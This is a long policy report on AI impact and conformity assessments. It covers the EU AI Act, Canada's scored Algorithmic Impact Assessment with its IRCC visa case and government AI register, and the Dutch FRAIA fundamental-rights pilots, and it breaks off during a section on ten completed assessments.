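# AI impact assessments and conformity assessments: what they require and whether they change how systems are built

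## What impact assessments and conformity assessments are

An AI impact assessment is a structured inquiry into how an AI system is likely to affect people and how to reduce the harmful effects. An organisation carries it out before or during the system's use. A conformity assessment is a procedure for showing that a product or system meets specified requirements. Several jurisdictions require one or both for some AI systems, and some companies carry out impact assessments voluntarily.

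A team making an impact assessment of a tool that ranks job applicants would ask whom the tool may harm. The tool scores each applicant by comparing their CV with records of past hires, then shows the recruiter a list with the highest scores at the top. Applicants who took years off work to care for children may score badly because few past hires had such gaps in their CVs. A recruiter in a hurry may never look past the first page of the list. The team has no ready list of such harms, so it has to look for them, preferably by talking to applicants and recruiters, and then decide what to do about each.

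A conformity assessor checks a tool against a list of requirements that somebody else has written. For a tool that ranks job applicants, the requirements might be that it keeps logs, that its developers examined the training data for bias, and that a recruiter can overrule the ranking. The assessor gathers evidence on each requirement and concludes that the tool meets it or fails it. A tool can therefore pass and still harm people in a way that those who wrote the requirements did not foresee. A thorough impact assessment can conclude that serious harm is likely, and the organisation may still go ahead unless some other rule stops it.

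The professional definitions reflect the same distinction. The International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA) defines impact assessment as "the process of identifying the future consequences of a current or proposed action". The standard definition of conformity assessment is "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". It comes from *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (2020), published by ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. A specified requirement is any stated need or expectation, detailed or general, and an attempt to demonstrate that it is fulfilled can fail.

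The same vocabulary distinguishes assessors by their interest in the result. The assessor can be the product's maker, a purchaser, or an independent body with no stake as maker or user. A consultant who works on the maker's behalf and under its control counts as the maker. The distinction matters for AI because, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), providers will carry out the vast majority of conformity assessments themselves for the uses that the EU's AI Act lists as high-risk.

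In practice the two kinds of assessment overlap. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025) covers a system's intended and unintended uses, its data and model, the people it affects, its foreseeable benefits and harms, and the measures that address them. Much of that material would also serve as evidence in a conformity assessment. But *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026), a paper on job-matching tools, points out that catalogues of assessment questions can organise tests and paperwork but do not lead to the formal declaration of conformity that EU law requires.

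### Where they come from

Impact assessment began in US environmental law. In February 1969, Senators Henry Jackson and Ted Stevens introduced the bill that became the National Environmental Policy Act. The political scientist Lynton Caldwell and other witnesses urged the Senate to add an "action-forcing" mechanism, according to *National Environmental Policy Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States. The result was the environmental impact statement. Before a federal agency takes a major action that significantly affects the environment, it must describe the action's effects, including unavoidable ones, and the alternatives. It must also consult other agencies and publish the statement.

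The law does not require the agency to choose the greener option. The Supreme Court settled that in 1980 and repeated it in May 2025, in a case about an 88-mile railway in Utah. The 2025 opinion, quoted in the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), called the impact statement "in essence, a report" and the law "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". Opponents of a project can still sue over a missing or inadequate statement. ACUS notes that agencies frequently lose these suits, and the project then stops until the agency has prepared a proper statement. But under this law, a court cannot overturn a decision on the grounds that the assessment's findings were unfavourable.

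The European Union adopted its own directive on environmental impact assessment in 1985, and most countries now require these assessments. Privacy specialists borrowed the idea. Clarke's (2009) history traces privacy impact assessment to environmental statements and to the "technology assessment" that an office of the US Congress practised from 1972 to 1995. In 1973 a US government report proposed that the designers of any new personal data system ask what purposes it would serve and how they might achieve those purposes without collecting the data. By the mid-1990s privacy commissioners and specialists in Canada, New Zealand and Australia were working on the method systematically.

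Clarke also explains why the word "statement" gave way to "assessment". People living near large projects had grown cynical about environmental statements. If the law demands only a document, a developer can produce one that glosses over the problems. The newer term was meant to shift attention to the process, with consultation before the document and review after it. Clarke considers an impact assessment much broader than a check of compliance with a particular law. EU data protection law moved in the same direction in 1995 by introducing "prior checking" of sensitive systems. It now requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before an organisation processes personal data in ways likely to be high-risk.

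Conformity assessment of AI has its roots in European product safety law. In 1985 the member states agreed that legislation would state the essential safety requirements for a type of product and standards bodies would work out the technical detail. Ződi, in *The EU AI Act* (2024), counts 29 regulations and directives in the present version of this framework, covering 26 types of product. The maker of a toy or a machine assembles evidence that the product meets the requirements and puts the CE mark on it to show that it conforms. For some products, an outside organisation called a notified body must examine the evidence first. The EU based its 2024 AI Act on this model and added the protection of fundamental rights to the law's aims.

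### Providers, deployers and risk

The AI Act divides responsibility mainly between providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses the system under their own authority, other than for personal use. The software company that sells the applicant-ranking tool is its provider, and an employer that buys it is a deployer. An employer that builds such a tool for its own recruiters is both.

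The division between provider and employer limits what an assessment can change. The provider controls the training data and the model. The employer usually controls neither, but it can decide whether to buy the tool, which vacancies to use it for, and how far down the list recruiters must read. If an employer's impact assessment reveals a fault in the model, someone has to persuade the provider to fix it.

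A high-risk AI system is one in a category that the Act subjects to its strictest product requirements. Some are parts of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Others appear on a list of sensitive uses, which includes hiring. These requirements do not apply yet: an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page notes. In the preamble to the amendment, the 

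The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that late technical standards and the late creation of national assessment arrangements made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers had expected.

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A mitigation is a measure that reduces a risk identified in an assessment. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) shows how much the definition of risk leaves open. One difficulty is deciding which event the probability refers to. If the ranking tool wrongly screens out one good applicant in a hundred, and its errors are independent, each good applicant has a 1% chance of being wrongly rejected, but the chance of at least one wrongful rejection among 500 of them is above 99%.

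"Combination" is even harder to interpret. If it means multiplication, a harm of severity 2 with a probability of 50% scores the same as a harm of severity 100 with a probability of 1%. Gasiola and colleagues read the Act as putting severity first, which would rank the second harm higher. They also note that EU institutions have given no specific method for the calculation. Providers and deployers who choose their own method may pick one that keeps their systems out of the high-risk class, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking".

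### Safety and fundamental rights

Product safety law works best with things an inspector can measure. Rules for toys set limits on chemical substances and mechanical properties, and a laboratory can test a toy against them before it is sold. Ződi argues that fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, are hard or impossible to quantify, and that their content emerges afterwards, through argument over individual cases. In the ranking tool, a developer can measure how often men and women reach the top of the list, but whether a difference between them is unlawful discrimination depends on the job, the reasons for the difference and the employer's alternatives.

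Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, likewise warn that the law's combination of product safety and fundamental rights can fail if it ignores the differences between the two traditions. Gasiola and colleagues are more hopeful. On their reading, the Act first weighs a system's potential harm against its purpose, and then weighs the benefit of regulating it against the burden. Their example is software that infers emotions in the workplace. The Act generally bans it but permits it for medical or safety reasons, so the same software may be banned or permitted depending on its purpose.

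This answers part of Ződi's objection. Lawmakers can do some of the weighing in advance, and numbers can inform it. But the framework sets no threshold for an unacceptable gap between groups, so an assessor of the ranking tool still has to decide whether a gap is acceptable, a judgement that a toy laboratory doesn't have to make. That leaves more room for a provider to judge in its own favour.

### Engineering decisions and levels of effect

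In this report, an assessment changes how a system is built if it changes an engineering decision, meaning a choice about data, model, thresholds, interface or human review, or about whether to build, release or withdraw the system. Examples include removing an input from the ranking tool and requiring a recruiter to read every CV that the tool places near the cut-off. Adding a paragraph to the privacy notice or running an ethics training course does not count, though either may be worthwhile. A borderline mitigation, such as a warning in the manual, counts only if it changes how recruiters use the tool.

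Researchers have long evaluated an assessment's report separately from its results. *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI* (Skoric, Sileno and Ghebreab, 2024) describes a 2018 framework for privacy assessments that grades the quality of the report separately from the privacy protection that results. A scale with five levels of effect is finer than this two-part division.

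| Level of effect | Example from the ranking tool | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone completes the assessment | The vendor files a finished form | The form |
| 2. The assessment finds a new problem | The team learns that the tool marks down people with career gaps, which nobody there had known | Records of what the team knew before and after |
| 3. The design changes | Developers remove career gaps from the inputs and retrain the model | A comparison of the two versions |
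| 4. The change lasts | A year and two updates later, the tool still does not penalise gaps | Repeated tests of the system in use |
| 5. Affected people are better off | Qualified applicants with career gaps get more interviews than they otherwise would | Hiring outcomes, with a comparison |

Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. Developers may remove career gaps from the inputs while the model infers them from employment dates, or the tool may improve while recruiters go on rejecting the same people by hand. An assessment can also change the design without finding anything new. For example, an engineer may have known about the problem for months but lacked the authority to fix it until an assessor demanded an answer. Conformity assessments can easily work this way, since developers can read the requirements before they start.

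A completed form is evidence of only the first level. Its author may have copied the answers from a template. Ződi says this often happens with DPIAs and expects it to happen with human rights assessments of AI. The mitigations listed on the form may be features that the developers had already built, or promises that nobody kept. IAIA warns that issuing a report only to satisfy the law is not typically effective impact assessment, and it stresses following up to make sure that organisations carry out the recommendations. Similarly, a certificate of conformity can show that the ranking tool keeps logs, but not that the assessment led to this, because the tool may have kept them since its first version.

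### The missing comparison

Even when a team documents a design change, the assessment may not have caused it. IAIA defines an impact as the difference between what would happen with an action and what would happen without it. By that definition, an assessment's effect is the difference between the system a team built and the one it would have built without the assessment, and only the first can be observed. Suppose 100 teams complete assessments and 40 then change their designs. If 35 of them would have made the same changes after ordinary testing, the assessments account for the changes made by the other five, but someone who sees only that 40 teams changed their designs cannot know this.

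Estimates of how much assessments change systems can be too high or too low. They can be too high because firms that volunteer for assessments may already be more careful than others, and because systems that the law singles out also attract lawyers and journalists, who may prompt changes themselves. A team that has spent weeks on a form also has reason to credit it with improvements that were already under way. Estimates can be too low because a developer who expects questions about career gaps may test for them in the first month. The finished assessment then records no problem and no change, even though the developer altered the design in anticipation of it. Estimates can also miss projects that companies drop because they could not pass, since these leave no assessment to count.

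The most direct way to find out whether assessments change systems is to compare similar teams that do and don't make them, ideally assigned at random. When a law covers every system of a given kind, researchers have no comparison group and must rely on dated records. Suppose the ranking tool's plan included career gaps on Monday, an assessor objected on Tuesday, and the developers removed them on Friday, citing the objection. The assessment very probably caused the change, but researchers still wouldn't know whether a routine test would have caught the fault a month later.

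## Canada's scored questionnaire for government systems

Canada's federal departments have had to assess new automated decision systems since April 2020, and they publish the results. That makes Canada a good place to look for dated records of an assessment changing a system. The requirement is in the Directive on Automated Decision-Making from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the central agency that sets management policy for the rest of the government. Before using a system, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire that produces a score. The score places the system at one of four impact levels, and higher levels bring more duties.

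The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that make or support an "administrative decision", meaning one that affects somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. Examples include granting a visa and hiring a public servant. The directive is a government policy, not a statute. Under the 2023 version, the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, decides what happens to a department that breaks it.

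### The questions and the score

The form has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a guidance page last updated in May 2026. The risk questions fall into six areas:

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
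| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |
| **Total** | **65** | **169** | |

Questions about impact and data carry almost two-thirds of the points. The impact questions cover areas such as rights, health and income, as well as how long a decision's effects last and whether they are reversible. The data questions cover areas such as personal information and security classification. Questions about the algorithm, including whether it can produce explanations for its outputs, carry less than a tenth of the points. A team can therefore lower its score more by using less sensitive data than by switching to a simpler model.

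A system's raw impact score is the total of its points on these questions. A score of up to 25% of 169 points means Level I (little to no impact), 26% to 50% means Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% means Level III (high), and above 75% means Level IV (very high).

The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points. If a system earns at least 80% of those points, which means 62 or more, the form deducts 15% from its raw score. Below 80%, the raw score does not change. For example, a system with a raw score of 90 is at Level III, because 90 is 53% of 169. With 62 mitigation points, its score drops by 13.5 to 76.5, or 45%, which moves it to Level II.

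A department should complete the form at the start of design and again just before the system goes into production, to check that the answers match what the developers built. It then publishes the second version on the government's open data portal in English and French. It must review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

### What the level decides

Some duties apply to every system the directive covers. Departments must consult their lawyers from the concept stage, test the data and model for unintended bias, monitor the outcomes, and tell people how to challenge a decision. Other duties depend on the level, and the table gives the main ones from the 2023 text. Its peer review row also matches the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

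| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Who makes the final decision | The system may | The system may | A person must | A person must |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Notice and a published description of the system |
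| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's deputy head | The Treasury Board |

At Levels III and IV, people who are turned down must also receive an explanation of the decision in their case, including the main factors behind it.

Peer review is the duty most likely to turn up a problem that the department had missed. The guide allows one to three months for it. Reviewers first check the department's answers on the form, and if they find errors that call for a new assessment, they should stop until the department has dealt with them. They then examine the data, the model and the bias tests, among other things, and sort their concerns into major and minor. A major concern often means substantial changes before launch. The department responds in writing,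 saying what it will change or why it rejects a recommendation. Reviewers cannot stop a launch themselves, but the senior official in charge of the programme considers their report and the department's response before the system starts.

### What the scoring rewards

The 15% deduction gives a department a reason to add safeguards. A team that is a few points short of the threshold might set up an audit trail or remove names from its data, and either could be an engineering decision in the sense used in this report. But crossing the threshold also reduces the department's duties. When the system with a raw score of 90 drops to Level II, the directive no longer requires a person to make the final decision or the deputy head to approve the system, and people whom the system turns down lose their right to an individual explanation. The department's own choice of safeguards replaces those the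 directive would have imposed, and the form does not measure whether applicants are better protected as a result.

A system also gets the full deduction at 62 mitigation points and none at 61, and further safeguards don't increase it. Consultation, which covers whom the department talked to and what it did with their concerns, accounts for only 10 of the 77 points. A team could score zero there and still earn the deduction from the other 67. This is a weakness because the people affected by a system often know about harms that its developers would not think of.

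For most scores, the deduction doesn't change the level. It moves a system from Level III to Level II only if the raw score is between 86 and 99, and from Level II to Level I only if it is between 44 and 49. The second move matters more for outside scrutiny, because Level I systems need no peer review. For example, a system with a raw score of 48 is at Level II, but the deduction lowers its score to 24%, which puts it at Level I.

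The online form makes these effects easy to see by displaying the raw score, the mitigation score and the current level. On its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* site, the Government of Canada invites teams to use the form as often as they need during design. A conscientious team can compare two designs and choose the less risky one, but another team could try different answers until the level drops. The latter resembles the "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues fear under the EU's AI Act, although in Canada the method of calculation is fixed and teams can change only their answers.

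A team that doesn't know the answer to a question is instructed to pick the option with the lowest score, which makes the problem worse. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a team that can't say whether a safeguard exists gets no credit for it. For risk questions, however, it scores an unknown risk as if it were low. Suppose the team with the raw score of 90 can't answer questions that would have added six of those points. Its score falls to 84, just under 50%, and the system lands at Level II without any safeguards. Many answers are unknown early in a project, and scoring each of them as high risk would give small projects duties they may not need. The second completion should fill most of the gaps, but a department that buys a system may still not know how the vendor trained it, and the instruction gives it no incentive to find out. Scoring unknown risks at the highest option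 in the second round would give it one.

Canada's employment department has a model for finding Employment Insurance files where recalculating the benefit would change nothing, so that staff can deal with other files first. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for the model, completed on an older version of the form, gives a raw score of 30 and an impact level of I, the lowest. The directive therefore required no peer review or notice. One safeguard the department lists is that officers will recalculate if a client inquires about their file. But a client who has never heard of the model has less reason to inquire, so the safeguard depends on a notice that the directive did not require.

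### The 2025 review

The Secretariat reviews the directive about every two years, and the fourth review ended with amendments in June 2025. The consultation slides, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed changes that would address some of these weaknesses. They included public notice at every level, which would cover the Employment Insurance model, and approval of Level I and II systems by a senior official. Departments would test for human rights violations as well as bias. They would also record complaints, unexpected effects and staff overrides, and use these records to correct the system.

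Another proposal would require each department to send the Secretariat a summary before launching a system. The summary, approved by the responsible official, would explain how the system is fair, effective and compliant with the directive. The Secretariat would publish an annual overview. A separate proposal was to list unacceptable uses of AI, such as scoring people's social behaviour, in a different directive. One proposal would loosen the requirements by dropping the duty to release source code, on the grounds that no other government code had to be released.

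These were proposals, and the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes the final amendments only in general terms: more transparency about systems and their impacts, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. It does not mention a list of banned uses. At least one of the specific changes appears in the current guidance, which now requires departments to approve their assessments as well as review and update them. The form has also grown from 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions in late 2024 to 65 and 41 now, and it gives departments more room to explain impacts and mitigations in their own words.

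None of the published revisions changed the 80% cutoff or the treatment of unknown answers, and both remain in the May 2026 guidance.

### A visa system that kept its decision trees

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses software to sort visitor visa applications. IRCC began with a pilot in 2018 on online applications from China, according to its *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary*. In January 2022, it announced that it was extending the software to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada (IRCC 2022).

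The software separates routine applications from complex ones. IRCC's briefing for members of parliament, *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), gives an example of routine applications: those from people who had approval to visit Canada in the past ten years. The software automatically approves the eligibility of routine applicants. An officer then checks whether anything else bars them from entering the country and makes the final decision. For complex applications, an officer does a full examination. The software never refuses anyone or recommends a refusal, and officers do not see its rules or its analysis of a file, which should keep them from simply deferring to it.

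IRCC's assessment put the system at Level II, which means "moderate" impact. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) examines the assessment together with the peer review of the system by the National Research Council, a federal research body. The paper points out that the department still answered "little to no impact" on the question about rights and freedoms. The department reasoned that the software only sorts applications, that its automatic decisions are all favourable, and that it follows immigration law.

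The two ratings are consistent, because the level adds up answers from all six areas. But the answer on rights depends on what the department counts as an effect of the software. A favourable decision harms nobody directly, but sorting also affects how long people wait, and someone whose file the software marks as complex misses the faster route.

The model the peer reviewers examined was a decision tree, which reaches its result through a series of simple tests that a person can follow. Refusals were a small share of past cases, so the developers had left out some approvals to balance the training data. The reviewers praised the model's transparency and agreed with the plan to retrain it every three months. They also recommended trying more complex models, including neural networks and random forests (which combine many decision trees). IRCC kept the decision trees because the alternatives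 would have been harder to explain.

### Whether the assessment caused that choice

IRCC's reason for keeping the trees is the kind the directive is meant to encourage, but the dates make it very unlikely that the published assessment influenced the decision. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) dates the peer review to 2018 and notes that it does not cover everything in the directive, which came into force in 2019. The model had been a decision tree for at least three years when the department published the assessment on 21 January 2022, three days before announcing the extension.

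The directive may have influenced IRCC in a weaker way. IRCC took part in workshops on the draft from January 2018, so its staff knew that the Secretariat was planning rules on explanation, and they may have kept the trees partly with those rules in mind. Anticipation of this kind makes assessments look less effective than they are. But administrative law already required departments to treat applicants fairly, and an immigration department that expects court challenges has reason to want a model it can explain. The public record does not show how much each of these reasons mattered.

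The directive did not require the system's other protective features either. It allows a Level II system to make final decisions alone, but IRCC kept officers in charge of every final decision and every refusal. IRCC justified its low answer on rights by noting that the software makes only favourable decisions, so the design earned the department some credit on the form. That could discourage it from automating refusals later, just as the question on explainability could discourage a switch to neural networks. Keeping a good design in place is a real effect, but showing that the assessment did this would require evidence that somebody at IRCC proposed a change and dropped it because of the score.

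The visa case reaches the first of the five levels of effect, because someone completed the assessment. The peer review did produce new advice, but the review came before the directive and recommended making the model more complex.

Departments may have better evidence in their own files. Under the directive, they produce two versions of each assessment, one at the start of design and one just before launch. Comparing them would show which answers changed during development. The Secretariat asks departments to publish only the second version, and the guide encourages them to publish their response to peer reviewers but doesn't require it. If the Secretariat required departments to publish both versions and the response, outsiders could trace a changed answer to a dated objection, with little extra work for departments.

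### What visa applicants make of it

Das and colleagues also studied the system from the applicants' side. In September 2025 they collected 3,227 posts, dating back to June 2021, from five Reddit forums about immigration to Canada. Software grouped the posts by topic into 42 clusters, which the researchers read and then merged or reinterpreted where needed. Three clusters, with about 5% of the posts, dealt specifically with visitor visas. The researchers analysed these closely and compared them with the official documents.

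They found three mismatches, the first of which concerns knowledge. The assessment describes the algorithm as easy to interpret and mentions audit trails and bias tests, but much of the material behind these statements is not public. Only nine of the 65 risk questions need a long written answer. Applicants therefore try to work out the criteria from one another's results. In one post, the writer asks "Is this not enough?" about a friend who was refused a transit visa for insufficient funds after stating that he had C$1,500 for a four-hour stopover.

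Another mismatch is that officials describe one procedure for everybody, while applicants ask each other whether their passport, or a US visa, will affect the outcome. The assessment reports an analysis of gender but includes little on nationality or wealth. The last mismatch concerns time. Forum members compare waits of 270 or 400 days, and one wanted her parents in Canada before she gave birth. A delay can cause such people much of the same harm as a refusal, and Das and colleagues argue that the assessment fails to treat waiting as a harm.

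The study is good evidence that the published assessment does little to help applicants understand their cases, but weak evidence about how the software affects applicants. People who had trouble are more likely to post on Reddit than those who got their visas quickly, and the researchers do not treat the posts as representative. Officers issue the refusals, and long waits may come from the number of applications or from staff shortages. The study does not compare waiting times with those before the software was introduced, and the software may even have shortened the average wait, as IRCC intended.

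The argument about waiting still holds despite these doubts, because it does not depend on how many people complain. The form has questions about how long a decision's effects last and whether they are reversible. A refusal counts as reversible because the applicant can apply again, but a parent who arrives after the birth has missed it. An assessor who had talked to applicants would probably have noticed this. IRCC did consult academics, immigration lawyers and the privacy commissioner's office.

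### Counting the assessments

In November 2025 the government published its first register of AI systems, with 409 entries from 42 organisations. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all of them and found that few had a completed assessment. It also cites an independent register from Western University in Ontario, in which only about 12 of 303 automated government tools (4%) had a public assessment. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) alone had published seven assessments by December 2023, according to *Q-1772* (2023), its reply to a question in parliament.

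It is tempting to compare a few dozen assessments at most with 409 systems and conclude that departments are ignoring the directive. But the two counts cover different things. As the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains, the directive applies only to systems that:

- help to make administrative decisions, which leaves out spam filters, translation tools and chatbots that direct people to a web page;
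- are in production, including pilots that affect real clients;
- date from after April 2020, or have changed significantly since then; and
- belong to one of about 97 institutions, which do not include the tax agency.

The register has no such limits. Only 39% of its entries, or about 160 systems, are in production, and 44% are still in development. The register includes the tax agency's tool for detecting suspicious transactions, and many of its entries are general office software. The directive also covers simple rule-based programs that would not usually be called AI, and these may have an assessment without appearing in the register. The government compiled the register partly from published assessments, so the two lists are not independent.

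The directive covers tools for government employees if they support administrative decisions, such as a tool that scores visa applicants for an officer or a program that filters job applications. The gap therefore can't be dismissed on the grounds that 86% of the systems in the register are for employees. To measure compliance, somebody would have to check whether each system in production supports administrative decisions, and the register does not give enough detail for this. For example, one border agency tool draws on 28 banks of personal data to flag travellers, but Das and colleagues found almost nothing in its entry about how officers use the flags. The exemption for national security systems may also apply to it.

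Chinook, a tool that IRCC has used since 2018 to condense visa files for officers, shows how a system can be left off both lists. The department maintains that Chinook is an Excel-based tool and not AI, and the register does not list it by name. The directive covers software that summarises a client's information for an officer, whether or not the software is AI. But Chinook is older than April 2020, so the directive would apply only if IRCC has changed it significantly since then. Lawyers have complained for years that officers using Chinook issue generic refusals.

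### The dispute over the form

The government says the form helps departments understand and manage risk while keeping requirements proportionate to that risk. This approach has several advantages. A fixed set of questions raises matters a software team might overlook, such as whether it has legal authority for the project, and the guidance recommends a team with several kinds of expertise. The scoring is public, so critics can check the arithmetic and dispute the weights. Low-risk projects avoid months of review. The Secretariat has also kept revising the form, which its staff call a work in progress (World Privacy Forum, 2024). Researchers have tried the form in a classroom, an experiment covered in the section on company forms.

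Das and colleagues object that with so many yes-or-no answers, outsiders cannot verify what departments claim about fairness. In *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the advocacy group AIGS Canada called for continuous monitoring and mandatory safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. It took nuclear power and aviation as its models. These requirements would be excessive for a tool that sorts benefit files but reasonable at Level IV, where the effects may be irreversible.

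In testimony on openparliament.ca, a witness who had worked on the directive recalled that departments wanted to know what standard they had to meet, but that nobody had developed one. The directive's 2023 text requires a department to have a process for testing its data and model for bias, but it sets no limit on how much bias is acceptable. If two departments found the same gap between groups, one could redesign its system and the other could launch its system unchanged, and both would have complied.

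## Fundamental rights assessments: the Dutch pilots and the EU duty on deployers

The Dutch government's Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA, or IAMA in Dutch) is a set of questions that lawyers, engineers and managers discuss, writing down their answers as they go. It produces no score, unlike Canada's form, which turns answers into points. Utrecht University developed FRAIA in 2021 for the Ministry of the Interior. Public bodies can use it for any algorithm they plan to build, buy or use, including simple rule-based programs that are not AI.

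In 2022 the Dutch lower house passed a motion asking the government to make the FRAIA compulsory for algorithms that evaluate people or make decisions about them. The government has since recommended the FRAIA but not required it, and has explored making an assessment more binding for certain types of algorithm.

The 2021 version has four parts. Part 1 covers the reasons for the algorithm, such as the problem it should solve, its legal basis and who is responsible for it. Part 2 covers the data and the algorithm, including accuracy and bias. Part 3 covers how staff will use the output and what that means for the people affected. Part 4 is the assessment of fundamental rights, such as privacy, equal treatment and a fair procedure.

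### Weighing a right against a purpose

Part 4 resembles the proportionality test that European courts apply when a government limits a right. In the current version, Gerards, Muis and colleagues (2026), in *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes*, break it into steps:

1. The team lists the rights that the algorithm might harm or protect, then keeps only those it will realistically affect.
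2. A lawyer checks whether specific laws or court rulings already settle if the harm is justified. If they do, the team skips to the final weighing.
3. Otherwise the team grades the infringement as serious, medium or light. The grade depends on how close the affected aspect of the right lies to basic values such as autonomy and dignity, and on how much of the right would be left.
4. The team judges whether the algorithm is likely enough to achieve its purpose to justify an infringement of that severity.
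5. The team looks for less harmful ways to achieve the purpose, and for changes to the algorithm that would reduce the harm.

If the team finds at step 4 or 5 that using the algorithm would be unreasonable, it must stop and go "back to the drawing board". A light infringement requires only a modest benefit and a brief look at alternatives, while a serious one is acceptable only if the algorithm is very effective and no alternative would suffice.

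Suppose a city council wants to use the applicant-ranking tool to recruit its own staff. The tool marks down people with career gaps, many of them mothers, so it affects equal treatment, which lies close to the core values. Rejected applicants can apply elsewhere, but other employers may use the same tool. The team might therefore rate the effect on equal treatment as "serious". It would then have to show that the tool finds better candidates, which is harder than showing that it saves recruiters time. It would also have to consider a simple filter for the required diploma as an alternative.

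At the end, the team weighs the interests that the algorithm serves against those it harms. It writes advice on whether to use the algorithm and on what conditions. A senior official or politician then decides, and must consciously accept or reject any remaining risks. Gerards and colleagues admit that this weighing can't be fully rational, because there is no objective way to compare, say, cost savings with privacy.

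### Fifteen pilots

In 2023 the ministry commissioned Utrecht University and the Rijks ICT Gilde, a government pool of IT specialists, to guide public bodies through the FRAIA. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports on fifteen pilots, one of them unfinished at the time. Eight took place in municipalities, and the others involved bodies such as the tax administration, the education inspectorate and two provinces. The algorithms ranged from simple business rules to machine learning.

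All the organisations volunteered. The ministry first invited only municipalities, but too few applied. It then widened the invitation and still struggled to fill the places. Some organisations had no suitable algorithm, and others had no staff to spare until 2024.

The standard format was five hours, usually spread over two or three days. Utrecht spent two hours on part 1 and half of part 2, two hours on the rest of part 2 and part 3, and one hour on part 4. The form had 57 questions, so groups had an average of just over five minutes for each. Groups ranged from three to twenty people. At Utrecht's sessions, one supervisor led the discussion, another took notes, and a participant typed the answers where everyone could see them. The supervisors collected feedback afterwards with a standard questionnaire.

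Participants said they gained new insights from colleagues in other professions and came to see why discussing fundamental rights mattered. They also found the process slow and hard to schedule, and thought some questions were unclear or irrelevant. Five hours was plenty for many cases, but others needed a closer look at data quality or the algorithm's performance, which groups often had time to discuss only in the abstract. A few people did most of the talking in large groups, and small groups sometimes had nobody who would ask a critical question.

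Several organisations could not tell when they had answered a question adequately, because the form set no standard. Straatman and colleagues also warn of box-ticking, because staff have a reason to write whatever will get them through if their organisation requires a completed FRAIA before launching an algorithm. Straatman and colleagues insist that the tool "does not test; it facilitates". A finding that an algorithm harms rights disproportionately is a reason to revise or stop it, but a favourable finding does not show that the organisation should go ahead. The FRAIA therefore cannot serve as proof of compliance, although some participants wanted to use it that way.

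### What satisfied participants can show

The report on the pilots documents no change in design, the third level of effect, and mentions no algorithm that an organisation changed or stopped because of the FRAIA. It does describe some cases that did not infringe fundamental rights but raised ethical problems serious enough for the team to take them back to the people responsible. One participant also said that the FRAIA had "brought things to light" on which the organisation needed to act. These are signs of the second level of effect, finding a new problem, but there are no records of what the organisations knew beforehand.

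The organisations may still have made changes. Utrecht's supervisors did not normally have access to the completed forms. They asked for feedback soon after the last session, when an organisation would hardly have had time to rebuild anything, and the report keeps that feedback anonymous. *Responsible AI Innovation in the Public Sector* (2025), a journal article by members of the Utrecht team on the same fifteen pilots, offers further advice on running the sessions.

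Timing also made design changes less likely. Almost all the organisations chose an algorithm that they had already developed or put into use, so the groups mostly checked whether earlier decisions had dealt with the risks. Early in a project, developers can still change the data or choose a different kind of model, but near launch the main decision left is whether to go ahead.

The positive feedback shows that people who tried the FRAIA generally found the discussion worthwhile. This matters for a voluntary tool, because people won't repeat an exercise they consider useless. But the feedback is weak evidence even that participants learned something, because they gave it to the people who had just led the sessions. In half the pilots, these people came from the university that had designed the tool. According to the report, sceptics were "always positively surprised" afterwards, but politeness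 may partly explain such a uniform result.

According to the report, the organisations that volunteered were already motivated, although in some of them only the person who had arranged the pilot was enthusiastic. They also chose their own cases and thought them at least good enough to show, so very risky or controversial algorithms were less likely to be included.

### Ten finished assessments

In a later evaluation, Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026), consultants working for the ministry, graded the answers in ten completed FRAIAs from five public bodies and interviewed staff. They counted an answer as complete if it covered every element of the question with reasons, sufficient if it covered the main elements briefly, and incomplete if it was missing or did not address the question. They did not check whether the answers were true.

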